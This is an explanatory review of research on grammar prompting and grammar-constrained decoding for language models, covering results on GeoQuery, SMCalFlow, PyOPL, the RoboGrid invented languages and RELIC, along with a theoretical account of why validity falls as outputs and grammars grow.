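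Enforcing the full grammar on the examples-only prompt raised GeoQuery accuracy from 60.7% to 61.1%, a gain of one program out of 280. Every program was now valid, but 38.9% still didn't match the reference. Slightly more than half of these gave the right result when run. The rest, 18.2% of all programs, were valid but gave the wrong result. For the Arizona question, `answer(count(city(loc_2(stateid('arizona')))))` would be one such error, because it is grammatical but counts all the cities in the state instead of only the major ones.

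Enforcement makes extra calls to the model only when a draft fails to parse, and it averaged 4.3 calls per question, so some of Codex's drafts did break the grammar. Because enforcement doesn't change valid drafts, the whole gain comes from repaired ones, and the repairs evidently produced the right program about once. When a model writes something invalid, it has often misunderstood which function it needs, and replacing the illegal token doesn't fix that.

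This suggests that the small grammar helped less by preventing syntax errors than by making Codex choose a set of functions and names before arranging them. Wang and colleagues reach a similar view from another comparison, in which each example showed the program's full derivation, with every rule marked where it applied. Full derivations give more information than a small grammar, but accuracy on GeoQuery was 58.6%, below the 60.7% for plain examples. The evidence is weaker on SMCalFlow, where accuracy was 50.0% with full derivations and 50.8% with grammar prompting.

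Syntax also seems to have mattered most on SMCalFlow. Enforcement alone produced about ten more correct programs out of 360, compared with 16 from grammar prompting. SMCalFlow's grammar is long, and the prompt had half as many examples, so Codex probably had a weaker grasp of the syntax.

It is also unclear whether the plan has to be a grammar, because Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the model does as well when it just lists the functions it will use before writing the program. They did try adding a comment to each rule with the matching words from the request, such as "Jean's manager" beside `FindManager`. This raised accuracy by 1.0 point on SMCalFlow and 0.5 on Overnight-Blocks, but didn't raise it on GeoQuery.

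### Functions that no example shows

Grammar prompting helped most when the examples lacked functions that the test questions required. Wang and colleagues removed every GeoQuery example that used any of eight functions, including `count`, `smallest` and `major`, and tested Codex on 447 questions that needed them. The share of correct results was 63.3% with standard prompting, 90.8% with grammar prompting, and 96.2% with a perfect small grammar.

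The source of this gain depends on whether the standard prompt also contained the full grammar, which lists the eight missing functions. It probably did, but the paper doesn't establish this. Wang and colleagues write that they "always prepend" the full grammar for GeoQuery, which, taken literally, covers both methods. But every prompt they print is for grammar prompting, and they define standard prompting as examples with optional instructions. If both prompts included the full grammar, the gain of 27.5 points came entirely from the small grammars. If the standard prompt lacked it, some of the gain came from listing the missing functions in the prompt.

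The baseline score of 63.3% is inconclusive. Codex could have reached it without the grammar, because names like `count` and `sum` are easy to guess. GeoQuery also dates from 1996, so Codex may have seen some of its programs in training.

Wang and colleagues also tested programs that differed from the examples in other ways:

| What was new in the test programs | Standard prompting | Grammar prompting |
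|---|---|---|
| Overall template | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Combinations of familiar parts | 77.1% | 86.6% |
| Length | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| Functions | 63.3% | 90.8% |

When the examples closely matched the request, the small grammars added little. In another experiment, the program chose the examples most similar to each request from a larger collection. Standard prompting then gave the right result for 96.8% of GeoQuery questions, and grammar prompting for 97.9%. The gains on SMCalFlow and Overnight-Blocks also shrank, to 2.8 and 0.8 points.

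### Other models and more familiar languages

To see whether the method depended on Codex, Wang and colleagues ran smaller tests with three other models, using 100 requests from each set and fewer examples in the prompt. The figures for GeoQuery and Overnight-Blocks measure correct results, and those for SMCalFlow measure matching programs.

| Model | GeoQuery, standard → grammar | SMCalFlow, standard → grammar | Overnight, standard → grammar |
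|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83 → 95 | 27 → 35 | 63 → 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75 → 86 | 9 → 5 | 49 → 67 |
| GPT-4 | 85 → 98 | 32 → 36 | 56 → 62 |
| PaLM 2-L | 90 → 87 | 14 → 17 | 59 → 62 |

Grammar prompting did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With only 100 requests, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance, but the GeoQuery gains for Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are larger than that. All four models are now several generations old, so the table is better evidence about the method than about current models.

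The method brought no gain for SQL, the standard database query language, or for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Wang and colleagues give no figures for this result and attribute it to how often both languages appear in pre-training data. If the small grammar helped only because it made the model write a plan first, SQL should have benefited too. The benefit may instead come from making the model consider which functions exist in an unfamiliar language, a step it doesn't need for SQL.

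### Molecules and planning

Wang and colleagues also tried grammar prompting on two tasks other than translating requests into programs. In one, GPT-3.5 saw 11 or 32 molecules of one chemical class and had to invent 100 new ones in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text (ethanol is `CCO`). Nothing forced its output to follow the grammar.

| Class | Chemically valid, standard → grammar | In the right class, standard → grammar |
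|---|---|---|
| Acrylates | 87.7% → 98.0% | 76.7% → 93.3% |
| Chain extenders | 60.3% → 96.3% | 55.7% → 94.0% |
| Isocyanates | 94.7% → 97.7% | 92.2% → 96.3% |

Small grammars can raise validity while doing little for syntax, because a string can follow the SMILES grammar and still describe an impossible molecule, such as one with too many bonds on a carbon atom. The small grammars list the atoms, bonds and branches found in molecules of the class, so they probably helped by keeping GPT-3.5 close to chemically possible structures. Enforcing the grammar raised validity further, but it significantly lowered the share of molecules that chemists could make from existing ones.

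The other task was planning, or finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A conventional search program looked for the solution, and GPT-3.5 only guided it. The model wrote a small grammar listing the actions it selected as relevant, then a draft plan. The search program started from that plan and considered only those actions. In Depot, a set of problems about moving crates with trucks and hoists, the search program solved 40% of problems without a language model and 80% with grammar prompting. It solved 60% with a fixed shortlist of actions taken from earlier solutions. Depot had only ten test problems, so the difference between 60% and 80% is two problems.

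GPT-3.5 was worse at picking out objects than actions. Restricting the search to the objects in GPT-3.5's grammar, such as crates and trucks, helped in only one of the three domains, so Wang and colleagues let the search use every object. Because the search program finds the final plan, these results measure how well GPT-3.5 chose actions, not how reliably it wrote valid plans.

### Later tests with the whole grammar

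Later work often takes the simpler approach of putting the whole grammar in the prompt. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, tested this on four diffusion language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, instead of writing from left to right. The models had to write C++ functions, extract information as JSON, and write the SMILES string for a molecule described in words. The table shows the percentage of valid outputs without and with the grammar in the prompt.

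| Model | C++ | JSON | SMILES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream 7B | 40.5 → 48.6 | 22.7 → 15.9 | 67.7 → 84.2 |
| DreamCoder 7B | 11.0 → 9.1 | 73.4 → 73.0 | 73.1 → 82.1 |
| LLaDA 8B | 13.3 → 6.7 | 77.6 → 75.7 | 58.2 → 67.4 |
| DiffuCoder 7B | 39.2 → 33.1 | 64.5 → 45.4 | 69.3 → 57.3 |

Adding the grammar raised validity in four cases and lowered it in eight. Three of the four increases were for SMILES, probably the least common of the three notations in the models' training data. For JSON, which would have been very common in that data, every model did worse, though two of the drops were small. The grammar may have added distracting text without any new information, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

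Mündler and colleagues call this baseline grammar prompting and cite Wang's paper for it, but their prompt contains only the rules, and the model never predicts a small grammar. Their mixed results therefore match Wang's preliminary finding about full grammars but don't test the two-step method. The models were also small, of an unusual type, and already weak at the tasks. Without the grammar, no model got more than 3.4% of the SMILES strings right.

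Two studies from 2026 include a grammar in the prompt but provide less evidence about its effect. In *From Text to DSL*, Baber, Hili and colleagues (2026) asked 39 open-weight models to write data models for applications such as an online ice cream parlour. Some compact models, including Gemma 3 12B, performed nearly as well as much larger ones. However, every model received both the grammar and at least one example, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Many first attempts also had faults such as missing semicolons, so a program sent parsing errors back to the model for another try.

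*Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (2026) removes the grammar-style prompt from a system whose model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, has had extra training for the task and is checked by a monitoring component. Without the prompt, the share of semantically valid outputs fell from 99.2% to 93.9%, and the outputs became less varied. Removing the monitoring instead of the prompt lowered the share to 60.4%. A model with this much support can mostly do without a grammar in the prompt, and one of the prompt's main effects was on which changes the model made.

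### A new language without examples

The prompts in Wang's experiments always contained solved examples, from which Codex could learn much of the syntax. The grammar matters far more when the prompt has no examples to copy. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (Rossi and Prestwich, 2026) tested this with PyOPL, a new language for optimisation problems such as scheduling flights or planning production. PyOPL is a cut-down version of an older language, OPL, so a model may be able to reproduce the general style but can't infer which parts of OPL are missing.

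They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, 80 difficult problems and up to five attempts at each. In the most basic condition, the prompt had neither a grammar nor examples, and after a failure the model learned only that there was a syntax error. Adding a document with the grammar changed the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Without the grammar | With the grammar |
|---|---|---|
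| Correct answer | 8 | 30 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 15 |
| Error when run | 0 | 13 |
| Did not compile | 71 | 22 |

The number of problems without a program that compiled fell by 49, a far larger effect than any in Wang's main tests. Fewer than half of those 49 were solved, and the rest compiled but crashed or gave the wrong result. So the grammar helped the model with syntax here, and once the syntax was mostly right, the main difficulty was choosing the right program, as it had been for Codex.

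Some of the improvement may come from the plain-English explanations in Rossi and Prestwich's document rather than from its formal rules. The explanations include points that BNF can't express, and Rossi and Prestwich didn't test the rules without these explanations. Solved examples could partly replace the document. With three similar examples and no grammar, the model got 34 problems right, although 37 still failed to compile.

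Even with the grammar, one attempt was often not enough to produce a program that compiled. With the document but no examples, 47.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's single-attempt programs failed to compile, as did 35.0% of those from GPT-5.3-Codex, a stronger model specialised for programming. The share that broke the grammar itself was probably lower, because PyOPL's compiler also rejects some programs that fit the grammar, such as those with a range bound that isn't an integer.

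One error from the same work, made by the older GPT-4.1, shows how a familiar habit can survive a grammar in the prompt. The problem was to schedule aircraft landings, and each plane had an earliest and a latest landing time. The model wrote the constraint the way a mathematician would:

```
EarliestLanding[a] <= landingTime[a] <= LatestLanding[a];
```

PyOPL doesn't allow chained comparisons, so this one has to be split into two constraints. The compiler's message showed how, and the model's next version compiled.

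The PyOPL results also limit how widely the finding about enforcement applies. Enforcing the grammar by blocking invalid output barely helped Codex on GeoQuery because, with 32 examples in the prompt, it rarely failed because of syntax alone. *Using Grammar Masking to Ensure Syntactic Validity in LLM based Modeling Tasks*, a study of several specialised modelling languages, reports that enforcement can dramatically improve results and that prompting becomes less promising as grammars grow more complex.

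## Can a model write in a language invented for the test?

PyOPL borrows most of its syntax from an older language, so a model can get part of it right without reading the rules. Researchers can remove that advantage by inventing a language, as Li and colleagues did for RoboGrid in April 2026. Their software makes a new version of the robot's command language for each question and can replace the keywords with random strings of letters.

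### How RoboGrid makes a language

Every version has the same parts: actions, loops, and conditionals that depend on what the robot is holding. Only the words and punctuation change. These are some rules from one grammar in the notation of the calendar example, with capitals for terminals and without the optional `else` branch:

```
<loop>        ::= LOOP <number> TIMES LBR <stmt>+ RBR
LOOP ::= "loop"    TIMES ::= "times"    LBR ::= "["    RBR ::= "]"

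<if_stmt>     ::= IF <cond> THEN LBR <stmt>+ RBR
IF   ::= "when"    THEN  ::= "after"

<action_stmt> ::= DO <action> END
DO   ::= "exec"    END   ::= "end"
```

Suppose the instruction is "Repeat 3 times: [ If holding key, then: [ Turn left. ] Move forward 2 steps. ]". The correct program is:

```
loop 3 times [
  when holding key after [
    exec turn left end
  ]
  exec move forward 2 end
]
```

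That grammar uses what Li and colleagues call a natural lexicon. Their alien lexicon replaces the keywords and operators with strings such as `v_pipo`, but keeps the brackets, numbers and names of objects. Here is part of one of their programs in both forms, slightly shortened:

```
if (has box_0 alt has key) after [ repeat 4 x [ ... ] ]
v_pipo (v_gsqe box_0 v_lwmz v_gsqe key) v_oklp [ v_zmew 4 v_buty [ ... ] ]
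```

The grammar for the alien lexicon still contains English, although Li and colleagues describe the lexicon as a test of purely symbolic reasoning. The grammar's rules have names like `loop` and `if_stmt`, and a line such as `LOOP ::= "v_takv"` identifies the string that starts a loop. The task would be impossible without some kind of label, because nothing else shows what each string means. So the alien lexicon mainly tests whether a model can look up unfamiliar strings and copy them correctly.

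### Three tasks

Each task has 200 questions. In the first task, the model is given a grammar and a program and must classify the program as valid or invalid. About half the programs are valid, and the rest have faults such as mismatched brackets or illegal nesting.

In the second, the model gets a starting state and a target state and has to write a program that leads from one to the other. Some of these questions are much easier than one would expect from the grammar. In the paper's example, the robot starts at (0, 0) facing north and has to reach (0, 46) facing west. It only needs to move forward 46 steps and turn left, so the model can ignore loops and conditionals.

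The third task is to translate a list of instructions into a program, as in the example above. The instructions come from templates applied to a randomly generated program. At each level the generator picks an action, a loop or a conditional, and at the maximum depth it always picks an action. With a maximum depth of 10, many branches therefore stop sooner.

### Results at depth 10

Li and colleagues tested seven Chinese open-weight models and three OpenAI models with the alien lexicon and a maximum depth of 10. They asked for a chain of thought and gave no solved examples. All figures are percentages. "Effect" and "structure" are the two stricter levels of correctness.

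| Model | Judging: correct | Goal: valid | Goal: reached | Instructions: valid | Instructions: effect | Instructions: structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0 | 100 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 83.5 | 100 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 6.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0 | 74.5 | 68.5 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0 | 96.0 | 76.5 | 40.0 | 34.5 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 60.0 | 38.0 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
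| MiMo-V2-Flash | 79.5 | 69.5 | 54.0 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 70.0 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 41.0 | 91.5 | 85.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Most of the models could write valid programs when they were free to choose simple ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini did so every time on the goal task. On the translation task, where the instructions determine the nesting, even these two failed about a third of the time.

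Judging programs well did not guarantee writing them well. Qwen3-235B was the best judge, at 92.0%, but only 40.0% of its translations were valid.

### What the structure score counts as wrong

GPT-5-mini had the strangest results in the table, with 121 of its 200 translations having the intended effect but only 12 having the intended structure. The other 109 programs did the right thing in the test but were built differently from the reference, even though Li and colleagues describe the results as a severe semantic collapse.

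Simplification could explain many of these cases. The structure score fails programs that work out the arithmetic, like the earlier `run 19 iters`, and programs that rewrite "(A and B) and C" as the equivalent "A and B and C". A model could reasonably think the instruction to match the nesting applies only to loops and conditionals. Li and colleagues don't count each type of failure, so the share of failures that are harmless differences is unknown.

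The effect score is sometimes too lenient. One of the paper's sample programs has a loop that runs (0 × 3) × (3 × 3) = 0 times, so no mistake inside it could affect the result. A fair score for GPT-5-mini would be between 6.0% and 60.5%.

GPT-5.2 has less of an excuse. It wrote 76 valid translations, and 44 of them left the robot in the wrong state.

Li and colleagues also give examples of errors that have nothing to do with simplification:

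| Level that failed | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Rule names copied in place of the words they stand for | `DO MOVE forward 5 END` instead of `do move forward 5 stop` |
| Validity | Markers for an action put around a conditional | `exec if ... fin` |
| Validity | Block never closed | final `}` missing |
| Effect | Wrong logical connective | "or" where the instruction had "and" |
| Effect | Program ends early | last move missing |
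| Structure | Block written twice | the same conditional repeated before the next step |

In the first error, the model interpreted the command correctly and wrote the grammar's label for each word, but didn't take the last step of replacing the label with the terminal.

### Reasoning settings and token limits

GPT-5-mini beat the larger GPT-5.2 on every part of the test except structure, and Li and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't consistently better at the task. The result could also come from a difference in reasoning settings. Many recent models can write a long hidden chain of thought before they answer, and developers can set how much they reason. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives that model's default reasoning effort as "none", while its *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* gives a default of medium. If Li and colleagues kept the defaults, GPT-5-mini probably reasoned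 at length before answering, while GPT-5.2 had only the visible steps that the prompt asked for. The paper doesn't state the reasoning effort, so its comparison of the two models is weak evidence about the effect of size.

It doesn't state a token limit either, which could matter as much. If a model reaches the limit partway through a program, the last brackets will be missing, and the result will look like a failure to keep track of nesting. MiniMax M2.1's 41.0% on the judging task is also suspicious, because guessing would score about 50% and a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. Some of the answers may have been cut off or unreadable, although a bias in the model's judgments could also explain the low score.

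*NARC Inspector* (2026), a puzzle benchmark from the University of Idaho, also had this problem. It found that the reasoning models it tested had hit the token limit on most trials and been graded on unfinished text. In September 2026 the team removed the limit and began rerunning those trials.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what makes the translation task hard, Li and colleagues varied one feature at a time with a single model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. With about 200 programs in each condition, some of the differences will be due to chance. Familiar keywords, for example, raised the share of valid programs from 21.5% to 24.5%, or from 43 programs to 49. The standard error measures how much a percentage typically varies by chance, and for a share p of n programs it is √(p(1 − p)/n):

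```
alien lexicon:      √(0.215 × 0.785 / 200) = 0.029
natural lexicon:    √(0.245 × 0.755 / 200) = 0.030
difference:         √(0.029² + 0.030²)     = 0.042
```

So the gain is 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.2. As a rough rule, a difference should be about twice its standard error to count as good evidence of a real effect. The next table shows the same calculation for the other changes. Unless noted, the starting point is the alien lexicon at depth 10.

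| Change | Valid programs | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth 2 | 21.5% → 42.0% | +20.5 | 4.5 |
| Maximum depth 20 | 21.5% → 10.0% | −11.5 | 3.6 |
| No chain of thought, at depth 2 | 42.0% → 9.5% | −32.5 | 4.1 |
| An "else" branch in every conditional | 21.5% → 13.0% | −8.5 | 3.8 |
| More deeply nested arithmetic and logic | 21.5% → 16.5% | −5.0 | 3.9 |
| Lisp-style brackets | 21.5% → 16.0% | −5.5 | 3.9 |
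| One solved example | 21.5% → 20.0% | −1.5 | 4.1 |
| Five solved examples | 21.5% → 21.0% | −0.5 | 4.1 |
| Natural lexicon | 21.5% → 24.5% | +3.0 | 4.2 |

Depth and chain of thought clearly matter. The effect of "else" branches is probably real, though a study that makes this many comparisons can produce such a result by chance. Li and colleagues also conclude that repeated parentheses are harder to track than keywords, but the drop with Lisp-style brackets is only 1.4 standard errors.

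The structure score fell even faster with depth. At depth 2, 78 of the 84 valid programs had the intended structure, compared with 1 of 20 at depth 20. Part of this fall occurs because a deeper program usually contains more expressions, and simplifying just one makes the whole program count as wrong.

Nesting can't explain all the invalid programs, because 58% were invalid even at depth 2. The model's settings may have contributed. MiMo-V2-Flash has an optional thinking mode, which is off by default according to *MiMo V2 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the popular program vLLM. The large gain from asking for a chain of thought suggests that the mode was off here, since a model already thinking at length would have gained less. Xiaomi has also released at least three versions of the model under the same name, the latest of which has better results in thinking mode.

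### Do models depend on the meaning of keywords?

Models scored higher with the natural lexicon, and Li and colleagues conclude that they use familiar words like `loop` to guess what a command does instead of working it out from the grammar. The data don't establish this, because a gap of three points or more in either direction would appear nearly half the time even if keywords made no difference. The scores for effect (17.5% and 21.5%) and structure (9.0% and 10.5%) are also too close to tell apart.

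The paper also describes a sharp drop across all models in the share of valid programs that have the right structure when the lexicon is alien. But MiMo-V2-Flash is the only model with results for both lexicons, and its share barely changed, from 42.9% with the natural lexicon to 41.9% with the alien one.

Keywords may still matter. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on validity runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 11, so a sizeable benefit is still possible. The experiment would need about 3,100 programs per condition to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. A paired comparison, with the same programs in both lexicons, could use fewer, but Li and colleagues report only the totals.

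The design may also hide an effect of keyword choice. The natural lexicon is only partly natural, since it can use `alt` for "or", `x` for "times" and `after` for "then". The comparison was at depth 10, where nearly four-fifths of the programs failed anyway. A test at depth 2 would have left more room for keywords to help.

### Other invented languages

Models have done far better with at least one invented language. Al Mazrouei (2025), in *Anka*, created a language for processing tables of data and taught it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a guide of about 100 lines in the prompt. The model wrote ten programs for each task, and 99.9% of its programs parsed. Two steps that find late deliveries and add up their cost would look like this:

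```
STEP find_late:
  FILTER deliveries WHERE days > 7 INTO late_deliveries
STEP add_costs:
  AGGREGATE late_deliveries COMPUTE SUM(cost) AS total_cost INTO late_costs
```

Anka is new, but it looks a lot like SQL. Its keywords are English words that describe what they do, each operation has only one correct form, and the steps follow one another instead of nesting. Even the multi-step tasks needed only three to five operations. Al Mazrouei reports that the model solved 95.8% of tasks, but that figure matches the average for seven of the eight categories, leaving out the 20 tasks designed to trigger common errors.

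Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, older than the models in RoboGrid. Its success shows that a language isn't hard to write just because it is new. *Anka* is also an exception to the claim in *Narcissus* (2026), an automatic programming paper, that a grammar in the prompt can't replace training on a rare language. Al Mazrouei didn't test a version with meaningless keywords or deep nesting, so we don't know which of Anka's features made the difference.

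At the other extreme, *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 randomly generated grammars with rules such as `S -> NT97 NT1`, in which the names have no meaning. Eight models from spring 2025 had to decide whether each grammar could produce a given string. Most did well with small grammars and short strings, but every model, including OpenAI's o3, scored close to chance with the largest grammars, which had hundreds of rules. This is a purer test of symbolic reasoning than the alien lexicon, but the models only judge strings and don't write them. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) describes an even sparser test, in which models predicted the next token in random languages and did worse than predictions based on simple statistics of short sequences.

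### Meaningless names in planning problems

The best evidence that names matter comes from planning. Researchers usually describe planning problems in PDDL, a formal language for specifying when each action is allowed and what it changes. The description is complete even if every name in it is nonsense, so a conventional planning program works equally well with any names.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 problems about stacking blocks five times, each time with more of the names replaced by meaningless ones. The share of valid plans was 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The 27.5-point drop is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real despite the small sample. The model never refused to answer. It produced more actions that were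 malformed or not allowed at that point in the plan, but the results don't separate these two errors, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from syntax errors.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran a larger test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), using 360 new problems from eight planning domains. They replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects with random strings.

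| Model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

GPT-5's loss is four standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss is only about one, so the names may have had little effect on it. It used many more reasoning tokens on the problems with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536, so it may have made up for the missing meaning by reasoning more.

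Recognising well-known puzzles in disguise doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's success. The model's chain of thought showed that it consistently identified four of the eight domains, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from their structure alone. But it failed only seven problems across the four domains it never identified, the same number as across the four it did.

These tests require a model both to solve a problem and to write the answer correctly, so the scores aren't rates of valid syntax. They do show that models vary a lot in how much they depend on familiar names, and that the strongest model depended on them least. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports a similar result on easier problems. Gemini 3 Flash, without extra tools, solved about 97% of problems across four sets, two of which disguise the names.

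The RoboGrid scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do now. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* already lists that model as a previous one, and the strongest models of late 2026 are several releases newer. RoboGrid results for them are hard to find, so it is still unclear how deep the nesting in an unfamiliar language can get before they start making mistakes.

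## Why does accuracy fall as grammars and outputs grow?

RoboGrid programs were valid less often when they were deeply nested, and no model in *ExtractBench* wrote a valid document when the task needed about 24,400 tokens. Long outputs are at a disadvantage because a single illegal token makes the whole string invalid, and a longer string has more places for one to appear.

### How small errors add up

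Suppose each token breaks a rule with probability e, whatever the other tokens are. Each token is then legal with probability 1 − e, and a string of n tokens is valid with this probability:

```
P(valid) = (1 − e)^n
```

| Errors per token (e) | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (0.001) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would fail on most strings of 1,000 tokens. A model could break a rule only about once in 230,000 tokens to have a 90% chance of producing a valid document of 24,400 tokens.

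The formula is only an approximation because errors are not independent. A model that applies a rule wrongly tends to do so every time the rule comes up. Twenty such errors may fall in one document instead of spoiling twenty, so clustering makes the formula underestimate accuracy. The risk of error also varies from token to token. A model will almost certainly get the colon after a JSON field name right, but it is less certain to close a deeply nested block correctly. If the error rate rises as the text gets longer and more blocks are open, the formula overestimates accuracy.

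### What checking a string involves

The error rate could also depend on the grammar, because some grammars take much more work to apply than others. The Cocke-Younger-Kasami (CYK) algorithm is a standard way to check a string against a context-free grammar. It finds which nonterminals can produce each piece of the string, starting with single symbols and then longer pieces.

These four rules define sums such as `x + x`:

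```
E → E T
T → O E
E → x
O → +
```

`E` is an expression and also the start symbol, `O` is an operator, and `T` is an operator followed by an expression. CYK needs every rule to produce either two nonterminals or one terminal, and a program can convert almost any context-free grammar to this form.

The algorithm fills in this table for the string `x + x + x`. Each cell shows what can produce the part of the string that starts at that symbol and has that length.

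| Length of piece | 1st: `x` | 2nd: `+` | 3rd: `x` | 4th: `+` | 5th: `x` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | O | E | O | E |
| 2 | – | T | – | T | |
| 3 | E | – | E | | |
| 4 | – | T | | | |
| 5 | E | | | | |

The first row comes from the last two rules. In the second row, `+ x` is an `O` followed by an `E`, which makes a `T`. No rule produces `E O`, so `x +` gets a dash. In the third row, the algorithm can split `x + x` after the first symbol or after the second. The first split gives an `E` and a `T`, which make an `E`. The bottom cell covers the whole string and contains the starting symbol, so the string is valid. The fourth row starts with a dash, so `x + x +` is invalid.

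To fill the table for a string of n symbols, the algorithm must try (n³ − n)/6 splits and compare each with every rule that produces two nonterminals. Here, 20 splits and two rules require 40 comparisons. A string of 50 symbols has 20,825 splits, which require about 10.4 million comparisons with 500 such rules. The work doubles when the number of rules doubles, but grows about eightfold when the length doubles. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) describes a method based on matrix multiplication that lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.81, which reduces the work only slightly for strings this short.

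### Why reasoning before the answer helps

An ordinary computer can make ten million comparisons very quickly. A language model can't run the algorithm the same way, because it does a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it writes. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that information moves up through the model's layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layer below. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

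Each row of the CYK table depends on the rows above it, so a longer string needs more sequential steps. Faster parallel methods exist, but the number of steps they need still grows with the string. A model that must answer "valid" or "invalid" immediately has to finish these steps within its fixed number of layers. A chain of thought removes this limit because the model can write down intermediate results, such as "symbols 1 to 3 form an E". Each result becomes part of the input, and the model goes through all its layers again for the next token.

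Theoretical results support this account. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place transformers without a chain of thought in TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. With a long enough chain of thought, they can go beyond it. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) adds that transformers without a chain of thought could not, in general, check a string against a grammar in the prompt even if their number of layers grew slowly with the input, unless a widely believed conjecture about parallel computing is false. These results concern inputs of any length, so they don't rule out success on short strings.

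He and colleagues also tested the limit directly by training small transformers to work out the result of a long series of operations, such as repeatedly rearranging five objects. Models that wrote down the running result after each operation were right at every length tested, up to 128 operations, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those results. Models trained without writing down running results did well only on short series, though those with more layers handled longer series.

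Large models benefit from reasoning too. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested language models on formal problems with inputs of up to 128 items. With reasoning off, the models reliably solved only problems that involve finding a single item in a list. With reasoning set to medium, GPT-5 solved most of the problems at every size.

Matching brackets was one of the exceptions. For every position in a string of brackets, GPT-5 had to list all the symbols that could legally come next, which a model needs to know to follow a grammar. But a string of 128 brackets needs 129 lists, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each list right 99% of the time would produce a perfect answer only 27% of the time. Altabaa and colleagues think the answer format probably caused the failures.

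They also compared their results with seven theories of what transformers can do, none of which predicted all the results. For example, small transformers trained for the purpose could tell whether most of the digits in a long string were ones, while much larger language models without reasoning could not. So the number of layers limits what a model can do, but a model can also fail at tasks well within that limit because of what it did or didn't learn in training.

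Training can also build one grammar into a model's weights. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained small models on text from long, ambiguous artificial grammars. The models wrote valid strings, and they moved information between positions in a way that resembled a table-filling parser like CYK. A model given a new grammar in a prompt has not been trained on it, so it has to look up and combine the rules as it writes.

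### RELIC and the shift to guessing

RELIC, the test with 200 random grammars, measures how well models perform as this work grows. The grammars have up to 500 rules that produce two nonterminals, and the strings have up to 50 symbols. Models could reason at any length, within any token limit, before answering yes or no. Petty and colleagues weighted valid and invalid strings equally, so guessing scores 50%.

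OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 70.4%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2%, GPT-4.1 nano 54.1% and GPT-4.1 53.9%, while three small open-weight models scored just below 50%. GPT-4.1 did worse than its smaller version partly because it answered "no" to most strings. Accuracy fell most steeply between about 5 and 15 symbols, and every model was at or below chance as the number of two-part rules approached 500.

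On easy cases, the models often used a sound method. GPT-4.1 mini tried the possible splits of a five-symbol string, much as the CYK parsing algorithm does, and found a correct derivation. On harder cases, some started with a good method and then made mistakes, and others used irrelevant tests. A small DeepSeek model was right to reject one string, but it did so because the string didn't contain `t27`, a symbol that wasn't in the grammar either.

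Petty and colleagues calculate that the reasoning needed to solve every case must grow at least as fast as the string's length to the power of 1.7, so doubling the length should more than triple the reasoning. As the strings grew, the models' reasoning got longer at first, peaked at around a tenth of the token limit, and then got shorter. At about the same point, the GPT-4.1 models switched from deriving the string to guessing from features such as its length.

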